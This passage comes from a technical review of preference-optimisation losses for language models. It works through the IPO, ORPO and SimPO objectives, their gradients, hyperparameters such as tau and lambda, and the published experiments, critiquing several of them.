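Taking logarithms of the solution for two responses and subtracting gives the margin of the optimal policy, by the same algebra as for DPO:

$$h^*(y, y') = \frac{g(y) - g(y')}{\tau}$$

At this point DPO puts the margin into a likelihood, whereas Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues minimise the squared difference between the two sides, averaged over pairs. If the reference model and $\mu$ cover the same responses, only the optimal policy brings this loss to zero. The loss is convex in the log-probabilities, so any local minimum there is global, but this may not hold in the parameters of a neural network.

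The win rates $g$ are unknown, since a typical dataset holds one vote per pair. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues replace the difference $g(y) - g(y')$ with $I$, which is 1 if $y$ won and 0 if it lost. This replacement is wrong for an individual pair. Suppose the data contains only two responses, A and B, in equal numbers, and judges always prefer A. A's win rate is 3/4, because half of its opponents are copies of itself and count as ties, and B's is 1/4. The true difference is 1/2 when A comes first and -1/2 when B does, while $I$ is 1 and 0. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that the errors cancel on average once multiplied by $h$, because each pair is equally likely to come in either order and $h$ changes sign when the order does.

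Each record can therefore count twice, once in each order:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(h - \tfrac{1}{\tau}\right)^2 + h^2\right] = \left(h - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 + \tfrac{1}{4\tau^2}$$

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, which leaves the IPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

The target of $1/(2\tau)$ is the midpoint between $1/\tau$ and 0.

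The proof assumes that the two responses are independent draws from the same distribution. Many datasets break this assumption, including those of Meng and colleagues, who paired the best of five samples with the worst. The loss still has the same finite target on such data, but minimizing it no longer solves the win-rate objective exactly.

*Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) extends the squared loss to problems with two kinds of judgement. Its algorithm first trains a policy with standard IPO on one set of preferences. It then estimates how the policy's responses fare on a second set, which represents a cost, and trades off the two.

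### The pull on the example pair

The slope of the loss with respect to the margin $h$ is $2(h - \frac{1}{2\tau})$, so the gradient weight is $2(\frac{1}{2\tau} - h)$, which changes sign when $h$ equals the target $\frac{1}{2\tau}$. In the running example, $h = 4$.

With $\tau$ = 0.1 the target is 5. The loss is 1 and the weight is +2, so a training step makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. With $\tau$ = 0.5 the target is 1. The loss is 9 and the weight is −6, so a step makes the chosen response less likely and the rejected one more likely. DPO would increase the margin at either value of $\beta$. With $\tau$ = 0.125 the target is 4, which equals the pair's margin, so the pair contributes no gradient to IPO.

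For a single pair under idealised, continuous gradient descent, the distance between the margin and the target halves at regular intervals. The margin settles at the target, whereas a DPO margin keeps growing logarithmically. If other pairs push the margin past the target, the pair's own gradient pulls it back, more strongly the larger the overshoot.

How fast this happens depends on a constant factor that differs between versions of the loss. The 2023 preprint uses the formula above. The 2024 conference version multiplies it by $\tau$, and some surveys use $(\beta h - \frac{1}{2})^2$, which is the preprint's loss multiplied by $\tau^2$, with $\beta$ in place of $\tau$. All three have the same minimum. At the start of training, where $h = 0$, their slopes have magnitudes $1/\tau$, 1 and $\tau$, or 10, 1 and 0.1 when $\tau$ is 0.1. With plain gradient descent, a learning rate that suits the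 first version would then be a hundred times too small for the third, but AdamW removes most of this difference.

### How the best margin depends on agreement

Now suppose that many judges vote on the same two responses, and a fraction $p$ prefer the first. Its margin over the second is $h$ in the records where it won and $-h$ in the others. The average IPO loss is

$$p\left(h - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 + (1 - p)\left(h + \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

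and setting its derivative to zero gives $h = (2p - 1)/(2\tau)$. For DPO, the same step gives $p\,\sigma(-\beta h) = (1 - p)\,\sigma(\beta h)$, so $h = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1-p}$.

| Share preferring the first response | DPO, $\beta$ = 0.1 | IPO, $\tau$ = 0.1 | IPO, $\tau$ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 1 | 4 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3 | 12 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 | 19.6 |
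| 100% | infinite | 5 | 20 |

With $\beta$ and $\tau$ both at 0.1, IPO's margins look far smaller than DPO's. Much of that gap comes from scale, because near an even split DPO's margin rises four times as fast as IPO's for the same parameter value. Dividing $\tau$ by four, as in the last column, keeps the two margins close up to about 80% agreement. They still diverge near certainty. From 80% to 99%, DPO's margin more than triples, while IPO's rises by less than two thirds.

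*C2-DPO* (2025) shows that IPO is equivalent to a classifier with soft labels $\sigma(\frac{1}{2})$ and $\sigma(-\frac{1}{2})$, or about 62% and 38%. For every recorded vote, DPO trains towards an implied probability of 100% that the chosen response wins, while IPO trains towards about 62%.

### The bandit experiments

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested the two losses on bandit problems, which have no prompt and only a few possible responses. Their policy had three parameters, one per response. They trained it for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine pairs, and repeated every setting with ten random seeds.

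The first dataset contains three comparisons: a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. DPO put all its probability on a at every value of $\tau$. IPO stayed closer to the reference when $\tau$ was large.

The three margins in this dataset can't all equal the target, because the margin of a over c is the sum of the other two. The IPO loss is lowest when the margins of a over b and b over c are each two thirds of the target, which makes the margin of a over c four thirds. So even at the optimum, a pair's margin can exceed the target when the pair shares responses with other pairs. If the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, the optimal policy's probability for a is 96% at $\tau$ = 0.1 and 45% at $\tau$ = 1.

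The second experiment examines a response that never wins. The paper describes this case as less damaging than the first but much more common in real data, where many responses appear once and lose. It reports that DPO drove such a response's probability to zero whatever the value of $\tau$, while IPO reduced it gradually as the regularisation weakened.

The printed dataset can't produce this result. It contains only two comparisons, a beating b and b beating a, so c never appears. Both losses then depend only on the ratio of a to b, and the parameter for c has no gradient under either. If the policy starts out uniform, both methods should leave the probability of each response close to one third. If the dataset also contained a win for a over c, the results would match the description, with DPO pushing the probability of c to zero and IPO stopping at 0.3% for $\tau$ = 0.1 and 23% for $\tau$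 = 1. The printed dataset is therefore likely missing a comparison, but this is hard to confirm because the code was not released.

The final experiment has four responses, three of which form a cycle. The first beats the second 99% of the time, the second beats the third 75% of the time, and the third beats the first 75% of the time. The fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. The paper reports that at $\tau$ = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth response and DPO favoured the first. It attributes this difference to the 99% result, which it says heavily skews DPO.

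IPO's choice follows from the win rates. Against equally common opponents, the four responses win 50%, 38%, 44% and 69% of the time, and with a uniform reference IPO's optimal policy gives the fourth a probability of 78%. DPO's choice is harder to explain, because when every pair is equally common, the DPO optimum ranks responses by their total wins, as a Bradley-Terry fit does. The fourth response has more wins than the first, so DPO should favour it too.

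Uneven sampling could explain the difference. If comparisons between the first and second responses far outnumber the rest, DPO's optimum does favour the first, while IPO's still favours the fourth by a small margin. The paper doesn't report how often each pair appeared.

The general concern about log-odds still holds. The ΨPO objective with the logit differs from DPO here because a cycle in the preferences violates the Bradley-Terry model. Under that objective, the fourth response has higher average log-odds than the first, 0.82 to 0.60. Raising the first response's 99% preference probability to 99.6% would reverse that order but add less than 0.2 percentage points to its win rate.

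These experiments mainly confirm the algebra. The problems are small and the losses convex, so ten seeds add little, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues left language models to future work. They still conclude that the experiments prove IPO is better suited than DPO to learning from sampled preferences. The first experiment shows only that $\tau$ controls the distance from the reference in IPO but not in DPO. It doesn't measure whether staying closer gives better responses. If $a$ really is the best of the three, the policy that always produces it has the highest win rate.

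### One target for easy and hard pairs

When each pair has only one vote, IPO uses the same target whether judges would split 55 to 45 or agree unanimously. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that this fixed target amplifies the training signal on hard pairs, where the true reward gap is below 1/2, and dampens it on easy ones. A gap of 1/2 means that judges prefer the better response 62% of the time, so most pairs with a clear winner count as easy.

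The objection holds for isolated pairs. If the true preference is 55%, the best IPO margin at $\tau$ = 0.1 is 0.5, but a single vote sets the target at 5. So IPO also overstates agreement, but by a bounded amount. As with DPO, pairs that the model can't tell apart share a margin, and the formula $(2p - 1)/(2\tau)$ then applies to the group. The margin therefore reflects disagreement until the model memorises individual votes.

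A uniform target also leaves the reference model's worst mistakes in place, so *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* suggests choosing a separate target for each pair according to the reference's log-ratio. That would fix the ranking, but it would require the largest changes on the pairs where the reference most strongly favours the rejected response, and some of those labels will be wrong.

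*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends IPO for noisy labels because a mislabelled pair has bounded influence. The effect on the final margin is bounded, since fitting one wrong label at $\tau$ = 0.1 takes the policy to 5 in the wrong direction and no further, but the gradient is not. Suppose that similar, correctly labelled pairs have already moved the margin to −5 as measured by the wrong label. The slope on that pair is then 20, twice its starting value, and it keeps growing if the margin moves further. Least squares is sensitive to outliers for the same reason. DPO's slope can never exceed $\beta$.

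The link to least squares is exact for simple models. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024)) considers log-linear policies, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of its features, up to a constant. IPO then becomes linear regression, with the solution

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{2\beta} (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top \mathbf{1}$$

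Each row of $X$ is the difference in features between a chosen and a rejected response, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and $\beta$ is the parameter that the IPO paper calls $\tau$. The solution is finite whenever no feature is redundant. In the same setting, DPO becomes logistic regression, which has no finite solution if some weighting of the features scores every chosen response above its rejected one. Halving $\beta$ in the IPO formula doubles every model parameter and leaves their proportions unchanged.

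### Responses that the data do not cover

The uniqueness proof applies only when the dataset's distribution covers every response that the reference model can produce. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give a counterexample in their appendix, where the reference model assigns equal probability to three responses but only the first two appear in the data. The loss then fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two and does not constrain the third.

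If judges always prefer the first response and $\tau$ is 1, the ratio is $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. A policy that gives the three responses 62%, 38% and 0% has the lowest possible loss, and so does one that gives them 0.6%, 0.4% and 99%.

No preference dataset covers more than a tiny fraction of the responses a language model can write, so real training always has this freedom. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) makes the related objection that IPO, like DPO, controls the ratio between the two responses but not how far each one moves from the reference.

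In the running example, the reference gives the chosen and rejected responses log-probabilities of −22 and −34. With $\tau$ = 0.1, a policy that gives them −17 and −34 has zero loss. So does a policy that gives them −27 and −44, although it makes both responses less likely than the reference does, the chosen one by a factor of about 150. The finite target limits the margin, so any limit on overall drift has to come from starting at the reference and from how the network generalises.

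### Choosing tau

In IPO, $\tau$ directly sets the target margin. The target is 50 with $\tau$ = 0.01, 5 with $\tau$ = 0.1, and 0.5 with $\tau$ = 1. A developer can compensate for too large a target by stopping training early. Too small a target is harder to work around, because further training only keeps the margin close to it.

The bandit curves are the only evidence in the IPO paper on how results vary with $\tau$. For language models, the summarisation experiment by Tang and colleagues is more informative. Their best setting for the squared loss corresponds to a target of about 1, or $\tau$ = 0.5 in the IPO paper's notation. Hugging Face's default of 0.1 would set a target of 5, five times as large, if the software sums log-probabilities as the paper's formula does.

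### Summed or averaged log-probabilities

The published loss sums log-probabilities over tokens, so a target of 5 is a total for the pair, regardless of response length. If only one response's log-probability changes, reaching the target takes an average change of 0.25 per token for a 20-token response and 0.0125 for a 400-token response. On long responses, small changes in style can easily add up to more than 5, and IPO will then pull the margin back towards 5 even if the policy has learned little about the preference.

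*Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (2024) notes that the whole family of methods shares this sensitivity to length, whereas supervised training usually averages its loss over tokens. The paper defines an averaging operator to handle responses of different lengths.

Averaging without changing $\tau$ makes the target much harder to reach. The example pair has an averaged margin of 0.15. To reach 5, the chosen response could contribute at most 1.1, because its average log-probability starts at −1.1 under the reference and can't rise above 0. The rejected response would have to fall by at least 3.9 per token, from −0.85 to −4.75. Its total log-probability would drop from −34 to −190, and the summed margin would be 178.

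For two responses of equal length $L$, an averaged target of $1/(2\tau)$ corresponds to a summed target of $L/(2\tau)$, so switching from sums to averages requires multiplying $\tau$ by $L$ to keep the same target. No single conversion works when lengths vary. Averaging also breaks the link to the KL penalty, because the average log-probability isn't the logarithm of the response's probability. With a small $\tau$ and long responses, most pairs never get near the target, so the loss keeps pushing their margins up throughout training and never pulls them back down.

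The two versions are easy to mix up, as the history of Hugging Face's TRL, a widely used open-source training library, shows. TRL added the IPO loss in the release *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer*. The notes for version 0.7.11, under the heading *DPO important fixes*, report a fix to the IPO loss that led to consistent results, but they do not describe the change. A later edition of Hugging Face's guide attributes its averaged loss to the IPO paper, but the paper does not say to average. The fix in version 0.7.11 may have been averaging, but neither the release notes nor the guide confirms this.

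That edition also gives the target as $1/\beta$, which is 10 at the default setting, while the paper's formula gives 5. The current guide equates $\beta$ with the paper's $\tau$ and no longer mentions whether the IPO loss sums or averages token log-probabilities. Two published IPO results with "$\beta$ = 0.1" may therefore have used targets that differ by a factor of hundreds in summed log-probability, and readers can only tell which target applied by checking the code behind each run.

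## ORPO: an odds-ratio penalty added to supervised fine-tuning

ORPO combines SFT and preference training in one stage. It trains on the chosen responses, as SFT does, and adds a penalty that depends on how the chosen response compares with the rejected one. It therefore needs no reference model or separate SFT run.

### What SFT does to the rejected responses

Hong and colleagues started with a pilot experiment in which they fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model from Meta, on the chosen responses in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons between assistant replies. During training they also tracked the log-probability of the rejected responses, which they left out of the loss. The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses rose together, and some rejected responses ended up more likely than the chosen ones.

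The SFT loss raises the probability of each token in the chosen response and lowers that of the alternatives at the same position. But a rejected response soon diverges from the chosen one, and the loss has no term for the tokens after that point. Much of what the model learns from the chosen response, such as the dialogue format and the topic's vocabulary, also makes the rejected response more likely. This isn't harmful in itself, since the gap between the two could still widen, but in this experiment their probabilities stayed at a similar level. The experiment covers one small model and one dataset, but the explanation doesn't depend on the model's size.

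ORPO borrows from unlikelihood training, which Welleck and colleagues proposed in 2019 to reduce repetition. Their method adds a penalty based on $\log(1 - p)$ for manually specified tokens that the model should avoid, while ORPO uses the rejected response in each pair. The unlikelihood baseline that produced gibberish in the DPO paper instead pushed down $\log p$, which has no lower bound. With $\log(1 - p)$, the curve flattens out as $p$ approaches zero, so the downward pressure on $p$ weakens.

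### The loss

With $p_w$ and $p_l$ as the geometric means of the token probabilities in the chosen and rejected responses, and $m_{\text{odds}}$ as the log-odds margin, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_w - \lambda \log \sigma(m_{\text{odds}})\right]$$

The first term is the SFT loss, averaged over tokens. The second applies DPO's logistic loss to the log-odds margin, without scaling the margin by beta. *RainbowPO* (2024), which compares several variants of DPO, groups ORPO with CPO. Both drop the reference model and add an SFT term, but ORPO also normalises for length and uses odds instead of probabilities.

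On the running pair, the SFT term is 1.000. The margin is −0.163, so the preference term is 0.778. With $\lambda$ = 0.1 the total loss is 1.078.

ORPO's use of odds matters because it computes them from per-token average probabilities. At averages such as 0.37 or 0.9, odds and probabilities differ noticeably. With whole-response probabilities, the odds ratio would practically equal the probability ratio. The margin on this pair would be +16, and the preference term would be about 0.0000001, too small to affect training.

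Averaging also changes what the odds mean, so they are better read as a score that rises with the average log-probability. Hong and colleagues explain that odds of $k$ make the model $k$ times more likely to generate the response than not to, but that holds only for odds computed from the probability of the whole response. The chosen response in the running pair has odds of 0.58, yet the model would write it about twice in a billion attempts. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the normalised quantity is no longer a true probability measure.

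The survey *LLM Post-Training* (2025) misstates ORPO's loss as $-\log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)}$, which is the logistic loss of the raw margin. It calls the ratio of the two probabilities "odds" and omits the SFT term. Software can also get the loss wrong. In the TRL code that Bakshi (2024) reproduces in *Paper Math and Summary*, the odds-ratio loss function takes log-probabilities as inputs and doesn't average them itself. If an earlier step passes in sums instead of averages, the code runs normally, but the preference term has almost no effect on a pair like this one.

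### The gradient

Since $p = e^{\log p}$, the derivative of $\log(1 - p)$ with respect to $\log p$ is $-p/(1-p)$. The derivative of the log-odds is therefore

$$\frac{d}{d \log p}\left[\log p - \log(1 - p)\right] = 1 + \frac{p}{1 - p} = \frac{1}{1 - p}$$

Combining this with the derivative of the logistic curve gives the gradient of the preference term:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{OR}} = -\sigma(-m_{\text{odds}})\left[\frac{\nabla \log p_w}{1 - p_w} - \frac{\nabla \log p_l}{1 - p_l}\right]$$

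Hong and colleagues print the gradient without its leading minus sign, so their version gives the direction of the update. Bakshi rewrites the gradient weight $\sigma(-m_{\text{odds}})$ as the rejected response's share of the total odds. In the running pair, the chosen response has odds of 0.582 and the rejected response has odds of 0.685, so the weight is 0.685/1.267, or 0.54. The weight is slightly above one half because the margin has the wrong sign.

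DPO's gradient has a similar weight but no factor of $1/(1-p)$. That factor depends on how predictable the response is:

| $p$ | Average log-probability | Log-odds | $1/(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −2.30 | −2.20 | 1.1 |
| 0.37 | −1.00 | −0.54 | 1.6 |
| 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.90 | −0.11 | 2.20 | 10 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | 4.60 | 100 |

The ORPO preprint of March 2024 states that the denominators amplify the gradients when the likelihood is low. The formula implies the opposite, since the factor is close to 1 for an unlikely response and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1. The preprint's next sentence correctly states that, for the chosen response, adaptation accelerates as the likelihood increases. Bakshi noticed the contradiction while working through the derivation.

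Much of the factor of 100 cancels. A language model computes a score for every possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own score is one minus the token's probability, so it shrinks as the token becomes certain. If every token in the response has the same probability, the factor $1/(1-p)$ exactly offsets this shrinkage. The offset is inexact when the tokens' probabilities differ. In a response with $p$ = 0.9 that contains one token of probability 0.3, the derivative for that token is 7 instead of 0.7, before dividing by the length of the response.

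For the chosen response, the weight and the factor offset each other and keep the gradient from vanishing or exploding, as Bakshi suggests. If $p_l$ stays at 0.407, their product falls only from 0.96 at $p_w$ = 0.1 to 0.71 at $p_w$ = 0.9. Bakshi's description does not fit the rejected response, for which the two reinforce each other. If $p_w$ stays at 0.368, the product rises from 0.18 at $p_l$ = 0.1 to 9.4 at $p_l$ = 0.9. ORPO therefore pushes hard against rejected responses to which the model assigns a very high probability, and only weakly against those it already considers unlikely.

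### The likelihood term inside the preference term

Gorbatovski and colleagues expand the preference term to compare ORPO with a related loss, aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT). One line of their proof drops a minus sign, but the result is correct:

$$-\log \sigma(m_{\text{odds}}) = -\log p_w - \log(1 - p_l) + \log\big(p_w + p_l - 2 p_w p_l\big)$$

On the running pair this is 1.000 + 0.522 − 0.744 = 0.778. The first term is the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response, which is also the SFT loss, and the second is an unlikelihood penalty on the rejected response. ASFT's preference loss is the sum of these two terms. ORPO's adds the third term, which makes the loss depend only on the margin.

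Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that ORPO's separate SFT term may be redundant because the likelihood term is already present. They then tested the preference term by itself after an ordinary SFT stage and got good results.

The identity is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because any logistic loss of a ratio can be expanded in the same way. With plain per-token probabilities in place of odds, the loss becomes $-\log p_w + \log(p_w + p_l)$, which also contains the likelihood term. The resemblance to SFT depends on how much of the pull on the chosen response the remaining terms cancel. On the running pair, the slope with respect to $\log p_w$ has magnitude 1 for the SFT loss, 0.86 for the odds-ratio loss and 0.52 for the probability-ratio loss, so the odds version resembles SFT more closely, at least in this case.

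But the preference term can't keep the chosen response likely by itself. If $p_w$ fell from 0.368 to 0.1 and $p_l$ from 0.407 to 0.116, the preference term would still be 0.778, but the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response would rise from 1.0 to 2.3. The SFT term penalises the fall in $p_w$. Without it, any protection has to come from the earlier SFT stage and from limits on how far training moves the model.

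### Odds or plain probabilities

Hong and colleagues argue against putting the per-token probability ratio, $\log p_w - \log p_l$, inside the logistic curve, on the grounds that it would suppress the rejected response too strongly while the model is still learning the domain.

*ORPO: Monolithic Preference Optimization without Reference Model* supports its choice of the odds ratio over the probability ratio with a simulation. It draws 50,000 pairs of probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes each pair's log odds ratio and its log probability ratio, multiplied by a beta of 0.2 or 1. The log odds ratios covered a wider range. The logistic loss becomes small only when its input is large, so when the input has a narrower range, the two probabilities must be further apart to reach the same loss. A model trained on the probability ratio would therefore have to make the rejected response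 less likely than a model trained on the odds ratio would.

The standard deviations in the simulation can be calculated exactly. For two uniform random numbers, the log probability ratio has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, or 1.41, and the log odds ratio has one of $\pi\sqrt{2/3}$, or 2.57. Multiplying the log probability ratio by 1.81 would make the two equal. The simulation multiplied it only by betas of 1 or less, which leave its spread unchanged or reduce it.

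The versions differ in more than scale. For a fixed $p_w$ of the chosen response, the table gives the $p_l$ that each version requires to reach a target margin of 2, where the preference term is 0.127.

| $p_w$ | Probability ratio, beta = 1 | Probability ratio, beta = 1.81 | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

In the first row, the odds ratio is only slightly gentler than the plain probability ratio, and a beta of 1.81 is gentler than either. In the second row, the odds ratio is by far the gentlest, and the probability ratio would need a beta of about 4 to match it. The odds ratio behaves like a probability ratio whose beta increases as the responses become more predictable, so a fixed beta can match its effect at one level of probability but not at every level. The difference should matter most for text with very predictable tokens,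 or late in a long training run when the model has nearly memorised the chosen responses.

Hong and colleagues also trained models with both versions on UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with responses scored by a strong model. With the probability ratio, the average log-probability of the rejected responses quickly dropped below −4, which corresponds to a $p$ of less than 0.02. With the odds ratio, this happened only once the model had started to overfit. They had predicted this, but they used the same hyperparameters for both versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probability ratio with a larger beta would have behaved as well.

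The comparison also does not apply directly to DPO and IPO, which Hong and colleagues name as methods that use the probability ratio. DPO and IPO measure the margin relative to a reference model, which gives +4 on the running pair, whereas the per-token log probability ratio is −0.1. SimPO is a much closer match because its margin is this per-token log ratio multiplied by an adjustable beta.

ORPO's log odds ratio can also be multiplied by a beta inside the log-sigmoid. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried this after a separate SFT stage, and their best values for chat and summarisation ranged from 0.2 to 0.7. A beta below 1 narrows the spread of the log odds ratio, which is the opposite of what Hong and colleagues' argument would recommend. Their argument concerns models that are still learning the domain, so both findings can be right, but the unscaled log odds ratio is evidently not best in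 every setting.

### Choosing lambda

The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between imitating the chosen response and separating it from the rejected one. On the running pair with $\lambda$ = 0.1, the slope of the total loss with respect to average log-probability has magnitude 1.09 for the chosen response and 0.09 for the rejected one, a ratio of twelve to one. With $\lambda$ = 1, the magnitudes are 1.86 and 0.91, a ratio of about two to one.

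Hong and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with different values of $\lambda$. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the average log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses stayed close together, and the rejected ones didn't fall. With $\lambda$ = 0.5, the chosen responses became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. With $\lambda$ = 1, both became less likely, although in OPT-350M the same value had lowered only the rejected ones. ORPO therefore did little to fix the problem that motivated it when $\lambda$ was 0.1, but the paper's best Mistral models used that value.

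When judges disagree, a larger $\lambda$ can make the policy less one-sided. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, each one token long, and 80% of judges prefer the first. The SFT term trains the policy on the winner of each vote, so it is lowest when the policy gives the first response a probability of 80%. The preference term is lowest when the log-odds margin equals log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Because the two probabilities sum to one, the margin is twice the log-odds of the first response, so this happens at 67%. Increasing $\lambda$ therefore moves the optimum from 80% towards 67%. If the vote is unanimous, both terms push the first response towards 100%, and ORPO, like DPO, has no finite target margin.

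The evidence on which $\lambda$ gives better answers is mixed. Hong and colleagues compared $\lambda = 0.1$ with $\lambda = 1$ on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that GPT-4 grades. Scores with the larger value were lower on extraction, mathematics and reasoning and higher on humanities, role-play and STEM. They conclude that a large $\lambda$ helps on open-ended questions and hurts on questions with definite answers. Bakshi objects that STEM questions can have definite answers too. MT-Bench also has only ten questions per category, so the pattern could be partly due to chance.

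*ORPO-Distill* (2025) uses ORPO to train a student model on a teacher model's reasoning and steer it away from its own incorrect reasoning. It attributes a different rule to Hong and colleagues, that 0.1 is for nudging a model towards human preferences and 1 is for strongly favouring one line of reasoning over another, and so sets $\lambda$ to 1. The original ablation doesn't support this choice, since mathematics and reasoning were among the categories where 1 did worse, though it may well be sensible for distillation. Gorbatovski and colleagues also got their best one-stage ORPO results with $\lambda$ = 1, the largest of the four values they tried, when training Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and testing it on general instructions.

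### The original results

Hong and colleagues compared ORPO with DPO on three sizes of OPT. The DPO models were first trained with one epoch of SFT on the chosen responses. To compare the two methods' responses, they used a reward model based on OPT-1.3B and trained on the same preference dataset. The table gives ORPO's win rate over DPO.

| Model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 41.7% | 48.8% |
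| OPT-350M | 49.4% | 50.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 70.9% | 57.8% |

ORPO lost to DPO or tied with it on the two smaller models and won on the largest. Hong and colleagues infer that its advantage grows with scale. Three sizes are weak evidence of a trend, especially as the settings were not equally favourable to the two methods. They fixed DPO's beta at 0.1 and its learning rate at 5e-6 throughout and trained it for up to three epochs, but they trained ORPO for up to ten. The reported standard deviations, nearly all below one percentage point, cover three rounds of evaluation and probably don't include variation between training runs.

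The ORPO paper evaluates larger models with AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with GPT-4's. All the ORPO models in the next table were trained on UltraFeedback, though the second Mistral model used a cleaned version.

| Model | $\lambda$ | ORPO win rate | Comparison models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 0.25 | 6.35% | Phi-2 with SFT and DPO: 0.78% |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 0.2 | 9.44% | Llama-2 Chat: 4.96% (7B), 7.70% (13B) |
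| Mistral (7B), first version | 0.1 | 11.33% | Zephyr β (7B): 10.99% |
| Mistral (7B), second version | 0.1 | 12.20% | Zephyr β (7B): 10.99% |

In early 2024 these were strong scores for small models trained on about 61,000 preference pairs. They are weaker evidence about ORPO as an objective, because Llama-2 Chat and Zephyr β, a Mistral model trained with SFT and DPO, came from other teams that used different data. The first Mistral model trained with ORPO leads Zephyr β by 0.34 points, with a reported uncertainty of nearly 1 point on each score. On the older AlpacaEval 1 it scores 87.9%, below Zephyr β's 90.6%. The paper's appendix describes ORPO as needing no special hyperparameters, but $\lambda$ differs between the base models.

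Phi-2 is the only controlled comparison in the table, and its baselines look faulty. SFT alone scored 0.11%, while Gorbatovski and colleagues' SFT model won 4.5% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons. That model was also trained on UltraFeedback's chosen responses, though it started from the stronger Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama-2, Hong and colleagues could not evaluate the outputs of either the SFT model or the one trained with SFT and then DPO. They count this in ORPO's favour, but SFT failed before DPO began, so a problem with the SFT runs seems at least as likely an explanation. If so, the DPO runs started from broken models and are a poor test of DPO. These results show that ORPO can turn a base model into a usable assistant in one stage, but they don't establish that its objective is better than DPO's.

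## SimPO: average log-probability with a fixed offset

SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token under the policy, with no reference model and no SFT term. It subtracts the rejected response's score and a fixed offset, $\gamma$, from the chosen response's score, then applies DPO's logistic loss to the result. Meng and colleagues call $\gamma$ a target reward margin, but it doesn't hold the margin at a set value as IPO's target does.

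### The loss and the push on each token

DPO's reward for a response is $\beta$ times its log-ratio to the reference, summed over tokens. SimPO replaces this with $\beta$ times the average log-probability and adds the offset:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

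The running pair has a length-normalised margin of −0.1. With $\beta$ = 2 and $\gamma$ = 1, the input to $\sigma$ is −0.2 − 1 = −1.2, so the loss is 1.46 and the gradient weight is 0.77. DPO's weight on the same pair is 0.40. The offset raises SimPO's weight from 0.55 to 0.77, and the rest of the difference comes from the margin, which is negative under SimPO but positive under DPO.

The gradient also divides by length:

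$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\gamma - \beta m_{\text{len}})\left(\frac{\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}\right)\right]$$

For the running pair, the table gives the size of the factor that multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability and the sum of these factors over the response.

| | DPO, $\beta$ = 0.1 | SimPO, $\beta$ = 2, $\gamma$ = 1 |
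|---|---|---|
| Each of the 20 chosen tokens | 0.040 | 0.077 |
| Each of the 40 rejected tokens | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Whole chosen response | 0.80 | 1.54 |
| Whole rejected response | 1.61 | 1.54 |

DPO gives every token the same weight, so a 40-token response has twice the total weight of a 20-token response. Meng and colleagues argue that long responses can therefore dominate DPO training. SimPO gives both responses the same total weight, so each token in the 20-token response has twice the weight of a token in the 40-token response.

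These factors only partly determine the gradient, which also depends on the individual tokens. *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) measured the gradient of each token's log-probability in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Most tokens had small gradients, but a few had very large ones, and these were mostly tokens to which the model assigned low probability.

An average over all tokens therefore includes many that contribute almost nothing to the gradient but still add to the length. Suppose the chosen response in the running pair had 20 more tokens, all practically certain. Its total log-probability would stay at −20, but its average would rise from −1.0 to −0.5, and SimPO's margin would go from −0.1 to +0.4. The factor on each of the original 20 tokens would halve even if the weight stayed the same. So predictable padding can raise a response's SimPO score, but not its summed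 log-probability. ConfPO would exclude such padding because it averages only over tokens whose probability is below the response's own average. Yoon and colleagues report better results with ConfPO than with SimPO on several models.

### Average likelihood and text generation

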